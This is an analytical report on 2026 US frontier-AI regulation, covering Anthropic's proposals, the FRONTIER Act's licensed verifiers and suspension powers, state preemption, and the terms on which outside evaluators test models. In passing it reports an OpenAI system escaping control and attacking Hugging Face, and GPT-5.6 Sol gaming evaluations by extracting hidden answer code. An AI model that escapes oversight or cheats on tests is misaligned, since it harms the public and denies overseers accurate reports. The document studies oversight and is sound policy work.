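The US government had recently used the kind of power Anthropic wanted to limit against the company itself. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. In June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. The legal authority the government used for the suspension is unclear. The newsletter thezvi, which names Claude Fable 5 as one of the affected models, called the intervention ad hoc and said it had damaged allies' trust in American technology.

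The October draft looks like a response to this episode. Under it, an official who wanted to suspend a model would have to persuade a judge, and every agency except the Commerce Department would be excluded. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted, and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded much the same. The connection is still an inference, because Cimino referred only to abuse in general when defending the blocking clause.

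The order of events suggests the suspension was only part of the reason. Anthropic launched Fable 5 the same week Amodei published his June essay, so the company had probably written the framework, including its options for court approval and limited discretion, before the government intervened. The dispute with the Pentagon had already given it grounds for caution. The suspension may explain why court approval, which was optional in June, became the only route in October.

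Fear of a hostile president is a good reason to involve a judge and a fair reason to limit an agency's freedom to write new rules. It doesn't explain why, under the draft, the judge should hear about harm to the developer but not harm to people the model might endanger. It is also a bad reason to weaken the states, since a company that distrusts the federal executive has more to gain from leaving some power with them. Anthropic may have feared hostile state officials too, but Cimino's stated reason was that some members of Congress won't support a bill unless it limits regulation.

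The draft might not have prevented another suspension. Cimino said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place, which is hard to reconcile with the clause barring other agencies from suspending a model. If the June order relied on one of those powers and Cimino's reading is correct, the government could issue the same order again.

### The principles of 30 November

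Amodei had already begun asking for more in September, when he called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he took a harder position because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents could do outside their assigned task. Both problems can arise before customers can use a model.

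The outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November therefore extends to training and internal use. It has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises in some detail:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, test and audit the models. Authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to society is unacceptable.
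3. Each developer takes in embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can stop training or deployment if a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

This proposal goes well beyond the earlier June framework, which only suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and the October draft, which had none. The government's power to block would depend on unacceptable risk and a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so the government might not have to show a judge that disaster was imminent. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that auditors would also stage simulated cyberattacks to see whether they could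 steal a model's weights.

Amodei also took a clearer position on state law, writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

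A power to block releases makes sense only if testers see the models beforehand, so the second principle comes much closer to requiring a test before every release than the June framework did. But it is an outline, and none of the published summaries specifies a minimum testing period or which results would make a risk unacceptable. How much difference the law made would depend on those details.

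The blogger thezvi welcomed the principles but doubted they would have much effect. He argued that the major laboratories already test their models and bring in outsiders, so requiring this achieves little unless bad results have consequences. He also thought an uncooperative company could easily write a risk report that met the law but revealed nothing. As evidence, he noted that Anthropic wrote a separate safety document to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. This shows that what a company files with the state can differ from what guides its decisions, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

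Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December 2026. Amodei has promised to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock had partly defended the October draft, but he was no longer willing to give the company the benefit of the doubt and did not believe the draft was weak by accident. He wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, and that the bill attempted none of what the essay described, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*.

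Bullock's suspicion is understandable, but six weeks is a short time to redraft a bill, especially one that now has to cover training and waiting periods. He proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it, which is a fair way to settle the matter.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's critics accuse it of bending regulation to its own advantage, but for nearly opposite reasons.

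Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants burdensome rules. In October 2025 he accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. In August 2026 he compared pre-release testing to the queue at a state motor vehicle office and predicted that China would win while American models waited, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his views.

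Anthropic's proposals don't fit this theory well. Between 2025 and 2026 it raised its suggested revenue threshold from about $100 million to $500 million, which exempts more small companies. Rivals still covered, such as Google and OpenAI, can afford evaluators as easily as Anthropic can. If Anthropic had wanted to burden competitors with paperwork, it would probably not have circulated a draft that let evaluators certify themselves and required no wait before release. Sacks has a better case against the November principles, because a general slowdown could help whichever company was ahead when it began.

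Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, worry that the rules would be too permissive. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so testing models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any testing law, including the ones Anthropic's critics prefer. It is a less convincing reason to have no tests, because a test that catches some dangerous models is useful as long as officials don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

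Hot Air also alleges that the outside evaluators would come from organisations tied to Anthropic through funding, friendship and marriage. It goes much further when it claims that Anthropic and its circle control these organisations. But an evaluator with such ties could go easy on Anthropic, or be harder on its rivals, without being told to.

Anthropic answered the general charge in its 2024 post by arguing that testers outside the large companies make regulatory capture less likely, because they give the public expertise independent of those companies. It also warned that industry-led groups tend to favour rules with high compliance costs, which large firms can bear more easily.

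The argument is sound if the testers are independent, which depends on who chooses and pays them. Common funding and random assignment, as suggested in June, would largely answer Hot Air's complaint. Licensing, as proposed in November, would help if the licensing body examined evaluators' ties to developers. The charge of capture is much harder to dismiss under the October draft, which would have let Anthropic hire and pay an evaluator that had vouched for itself.

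## The FRONTIER Act and the positions of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic's October draft competed with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would make the largest developers hire licensed outsiders to assess their safety measures at least twice a year, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model without first going to court. OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits. The head of Google DeepMind has proposed a different kind of body. Microsoft's and xAI's positions on the bill are unclear.

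### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their duties would grow with their size, which would be measured over the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside scrutiny |
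|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Must disclose how far outsiders helped assess each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also needs a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also needs continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, liked the spending tests because they leave start-ups alone, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But a company must also meet the revenue test. A new laboratory that spent $15 billion on research and earned $1 billion would have an auditor but no verifier, even if its model was the most capable in the world, and if it had earned nothing it would have neither. The Massachusetts House amendment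 avoids this problem by covering companies that meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### What a licensed verifier would do

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers closely follows Illinois's, and the auditor would need no licence. Unlike in Illinois, a federal official would write minimum requirements for the framework, so a developer would find it harder to pass by promising very little.

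Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO. To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could approve the application only after finding that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. Fathom, which developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the technology changes, whereas a test written into a statute would soon be out of date.

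The developer would choose a licensed verifier, which would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months on the risks from models used internally and those on the market. The under secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the under secretary could review redactions that federal or state officials thought too broad.

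This is grade 4 on the scale used earlier, independent evaluation with public findings, because the verifier makes its own judgement of the risk. The bill doesn't expressly require the verifier to run tests on a model, although an applicant with no tests in its plan would struggle to get a licence. It also doesn't require developers to wait for a report before releasing a model. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

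The hardest part of the verifier's job would be deciding what counts as safe enough. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. The same model might speed up drug research and save more lives than that. The bill gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risk, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

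The licensing rules create the opposite incentive. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It would therefore be safer for a verifier to warn its client than to reassure it. This addresses evaluator shopping better than Anthropic's October draft did, but it depends on the under secretary noticing bad work. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could go for years without one. The under secretary would have the power to order extra assessments, and could use it to have a second verifier check the first one's findings.

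The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might take on the work, since missing one danger could bankrupt them. But with such broad immunity, lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers to do good work, and ensuring quality would fall almost entirely to the licensing office.

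### From a bad report to a fix

After receiving a report, a developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate, which the under secretary would see. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the recommended changes, and its fines are for offences such as refusing access or failing to hire a verifier. A developer that responded on time but openly rejected the recommendations might therefore not break any rule.

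The government's main remedy would be the emergency power, which it could use only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would let officials push companies to close gaps earlier. The lack of such tools is a serious weakness, because most of what a good evaluator finds will pose some risk without being an emergency.

Verification would also start late. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first IVO with room for clients is licensed. If that licence came on 1 January 2028, a developer could wait until January 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until July of that year.

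### The power to suspend a model

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could act without a verifier's finding. This power puts the bill partly at grade 5, though only for emergencies and at the secretary's discretion.

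An order would begin provisionally, on a preliminary finding. The secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close. Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing until 11 March.
2. If it asked on the last day, the secretary would have to decide by 10 April, and would bear the burden of justifying the order.
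3. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest unless the secretary replaced it with a final one.
4. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, a developer might lose more than six weeks of business without any court considering whether the order was lawful. The secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different. A judge could overturn a final order for being arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge disagreed with it. Anthropic's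 draft would instead have required the government to persuade a judge before it suspended anything.

The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is also broader than the phrase suggests. It means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, a model with a dangerous enough capability presents such a risk as soon as people can use it, even if nobody is plotting an attack. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require something closer to an actual threat. The verifiers' duty to report would depend on the same definition, so the court's interpretation would matter well beyond the rare cases of suspension.

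Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped system as a reason for the bill. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, and the under secretary could then have ordered a new assessment. A suspension would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have had to find a risk of far greater harm than the attack caused.

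The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection against improvised orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. It wouldn't stop orders based on other grounds, such as export controls.

### Permanent preemption of state audits

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would also rule out the evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate has approved. States could still pass general laws, protect children, and regulate how people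 and businesses use AI.

States would keep a role in enforcement, but they could enforce only the requirements Congress set. A state attorney general who opted in would receive developers' reports and could sue for up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

The bill sets no later start date for its preemption of state laws, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit would begin a year after enactment. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, California would presumably have to stop enforcing its requirement for a published framework immediately, a year before the federal requirement began. Congress could easily fix this by letting state laws stand until the corresponding federal duty takes effect.

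### What changed after June

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Charlie Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought the harm from its preemption of state laws would outweigh the good in the rest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation, also criticised the preemption clause. The co-chairs of a separate House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

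The sponsors then split the draft into several bills and put most of its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published an outline of further changes on 19 November.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only the very large tier | More verification than in July |
| Federal body | CAISI, with permanent legal standing | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department |
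| Power to intervene | Fines and court injunctions | Adds suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Adds orders to correct inadequate safeguards |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Wider reporting |
| State laws displaced | All laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws in three areas, with no end date | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

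The details of the June draft come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

The July bill improved on the draft by shortening the deadline for reporting incidents, adding the power to suspend models and preempting fewer kinds of state law. For external testing, however, its preemption was worse for the states, because both versions preempted state law on audits but only the draft's preemption would have expired. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, was still criticising a three-year preemption in December because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was evidently describing the June version, but his objection applies more strongly to preemption with no expiry date.

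### Trahan's rewrite and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and said the package's separate bills could be brought together for a December floor vote. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January, which reduced their need to accept a compromise.

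Trahan's outline would change preemption so that the federal law sets a minimum and states could keep any law that is more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Officials could also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Fathom had requested a similar power. New audit requirements would cover AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

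A floor would still leave room for disputes. The Massachusetts Senate's bill would require evaluations every four months, by an evaluator that need not be licensed, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require them every six months by a licensed one. Either the statute would have to define how to compare the two, or a court would have to decide which protects people better. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

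The current bill will die if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and a Republican president would have to sign any new bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

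Some Democrats want to go much further. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed that AI companies hold renewable federal charters. Under her plan, high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Her plan is closer to the licensing agency that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023 than the FRONTIER Act is.

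### OpenAI

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, a change from the voluntary cooperation it had proposed to the White House in March 2025.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, became more specific within a week. At a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, he expressed support for the FRONTIER Act's proposal for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for a third party to assess developers' work. Altman had recommended independent audits in his 2023 testimony but had not tied the idea to a particular bill.

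OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. CBS identifies just one of them, the audit requirement, and even that is ambiguous, because the bill contains both a yearly compliance audit and an assessment by a licensed verifier every six months. If Lehane meant only the yearly audit, OpenAI was asking Congress for what it had already accepted in Illinois. If he meant both, it was also agreeing to have outsiders judge its safeguards twice a year, only weeks after it had objected to similar evaluations in Massachusetts.

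The two positions could be consistent, because a company can plan more easily for a licensed verifier under one national rule than for evaluators of uneven quality in several states, and six months is a longer interval than four. But OpenAI had also complained about how much work the Massachusetts evaluations would involve, and much of that complaint would apply to the federal assessments too.

OpenAI's position on the suspension power is unclear. Altman rejected prior approval in 2025, but a company could oppose needing permission for every release and still accept a power to intervene in an emergency.

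The evidence about preemption is better. OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 for protection from state rules, and in July 2026 Lehane called its campaign for matching state laws "reverse federalism". The July bill would have given the company a uniform standard and blocked Massachusetts from adding to it. OpenAI therefore had good reason to like the preemption clause, but its support for "parts" of the bill doesn't show that it endorsed that clause.

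OpenAI wants both federal audits and preemption of state rules. Trahan's rewrite would keep the federal audit that Lehane praised but let states require more. If OpenAI backed the new version, that would be strong evidence that it values the audits for their own sake. If it withdrew its support, preemption was probably the main reason it had supported the bill.

### Google

Google's position must be inferred from its leaders' proposals and its conduct in the states. In July, the month Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body like FINRA, the brokerage industry's supervisor. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. If Hassabis meant AI developers to face a similar requirement, he was accepting compulsory supervision by an outside body, which goes further than the voluntary testing agreement Google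 signed in May.

His proposal would give supervision to a single standards body, while under the FRONTIER Act a government official would license several verifiers, which would compete for clients. A single body would prevent developers from shopping for an easy verifier and could bring scarce experts together. But if the industry ran it, the companies under examination could influence the tests. The FRONTIER Act deals better with that conflict of interest on paper, because a verifier must prove its independence from the industry to get a licence.

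Hassabis's proposal is good evidence that Google's AI leadership favours common standards with some outside oversight, but it is not an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act. Google's view of the bill's audits, suspension power and preemption clause is unclear. We can't infer it from the company's opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations, since a company can oppose a state rule but support the same rule from Congress. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates, but this is weak evidence of Google's own position.

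### Microsoft

Microsoft may have less at stake than the others. The bill regulates companies that train frontier models, and Microsoft would not count as the developer of another company's model just because it sells access to it. Hendrix named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as examples of firms that the June draft would cover. He did not name Microsoft, but the omission proves little because he was only giving examples. If Microsoft trained a model above the computing threshold, the company's size would probably put it in the top tier.

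Microsoft's position on the FRONTIER Act is unclear. In Senate testimony, Microsoft's Brad Smith favoured licensing in 2023 and common standards in 2025, but Microsoft was the only one of the six developers that did not sign the White House accord, a voluntary promise of outside assessment. This doesn't show that Microsoft would oppose a law requiring such assessment, since it might think the promise too weak or irrelevant to its business.

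### xAI

The bill would cover xAI, based on CSIS's count of models above the computing threshold. xAI's position on the bill is unclear, and its record is mixed. Musk backed SB 1047 and signed the White House accord, both of which provided for outside scrutiny.

But xAI also challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court, as did the Justice Department. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

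The suit is more expensive and deliberate than a post on X, so it is stronger evidence of what xAI will fight. But it has limited relevance to external testing, because the Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with catastrophic risk. The suit shows that xAI will challenge a state AI law it dislikes, but xAI could still accept a federal audit.

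### Trade associations

Two trade associations, BSA (the Business Software Alliance) and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. BSA represents software companies, and the council represents a wider range of technology firms. The draft included mandatory verification, so the industry did not consider outside scrutiny sufficient reason to oppose it. But the draft also offered three years of relief from state laws on AI development, and the endorsements don't show which part persuaded the two groups or what any individual member thought.

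The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade group, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. Matt Schruers, its chief executive, said on 1 December that the aim should be a consistent national approach and that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". He wanted lawmakers to decide first what an audit measures and against which standards, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith).

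The FRONTIER Act would settle only some of this in advance. It sets the goal, directs the under secretary to write minimum requirements, and leaves verifiers to propose the methods. An established international standard would give companies more certainty, but committees usually take years to agree on one. Under the bill, a verifier whose methods became obsolete would have to replace them or lose its licence.

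## Conditions developers attach to external testing

The bills before Congress would set in law how outsiders examine a developer's models. Until one passes, developers and private testers negotiate the terms in each contract, and a developer can refuse any term it dislikes. The fullest evidence of what developers insist on comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's.

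### The September promises and the terms that followed

Amodei made the promise on 12 September, and Altman matched it the same day. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its first team had begun work within about five weeks. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

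Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture (the design of the neural network) from external evaluators. It fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will usually try to share these details when a question depends on them.

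Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for external evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and gives it employee-like access. No other evaluator has this much access.

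OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on CNA's account of Anthropic's terms.

| Evaluator | Works with | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Approval needed |
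| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Early stage | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | After redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Nothing on internal-only models |
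| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise".

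The blogger thezvi welcomed the projects but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the work as support for its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible, since the accord calls for an outside assessment of safety controls and does not mention employee-level access.

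### Choosing and paying the tester

Developers choose their private testers, and they have a fair reason to want a say, because testers see trade secrets and sometimes handle dangerous models. But a tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

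In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but said in a company post quoted by CNBC that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs developers to give it access.

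Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

### Access to models, records and staff

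By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready for public release or intended for it. It grants deeper access, such as a version without safeguards, when it thinks an evaluation needs it. This caution is reasonable because a leaked model without safeguards could do real damage, but there is a risk in letting the company decide what an evaluation needs.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much detail a tester may need (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards. METR tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of software tasks that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR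 trusted neither figure. A tester who saw only the final scores could have reported the higher estimate.

METR wants even more access for investigating serious incidents. Its researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October, METR added that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, and asked for private interviews with staff.

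Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this, but OpenAI's do not. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its project with METR was narrower than METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it needs a new agreement to follow a problem into OpenAI's other models. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

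UK AISI has to negotiate for access too. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that joint work with the institutes included attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse.

### Control over publication

OpenAI's standard contract requires assessors to get written approval before they publish, and it treats anything they produce with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The company therefore has the most control over assessors' warnings before a model's release, when those warnings would be most useful to the public.

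METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review of METR's June report would be a check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR said the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Anthropic used to have similar power. It could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on METR's site in October, though it redacted nothing. CNA reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish before becoming more open in negotiations. Anthropic now cannot veto the embedded METR team's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions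 in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

A separate assessment in November, which Anthropic and METR had begun planning before the September promise, still allowed broad redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In an accompanying report, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

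ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. The second reason is serious, but it would justify hiding the methods behind the acceleration more easily than hiding its size.

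Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that people were discussing auditing before the science could support it, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An accountant can vouch for undisclosed records because accountants agree on how to read them, but two AI evaluators might interpret the same evidence differently, so outside scientists need to see as much of it as possible.

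Apollo's terms add that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The condition protects OpenAI from rumours, but a true warning that Apollo cannot verify might never appear in the report. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

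### The tester's own security

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asked that evaluators with sensitive access be legally required to protect that access in proportion to the possible damage. A model without safeguards could do as much harm if stolen from a tester as if stolen from the developer.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR's *Updates* reports that attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

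Strict security can also weaken a test. Small organisations may not be able to afford it, which leaves fewer testers to choose from. METR's six-person team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but those colleagues cannot check the team's work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the team takes up more than a tenth of them.

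### Time

Developers want limits on testing because a long review can delay a launch. Meta made the clearest objection when Zuckerberg argued against a fixed review timetable. Evaluators, however, worry that reviews will be too short. METR says a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months.

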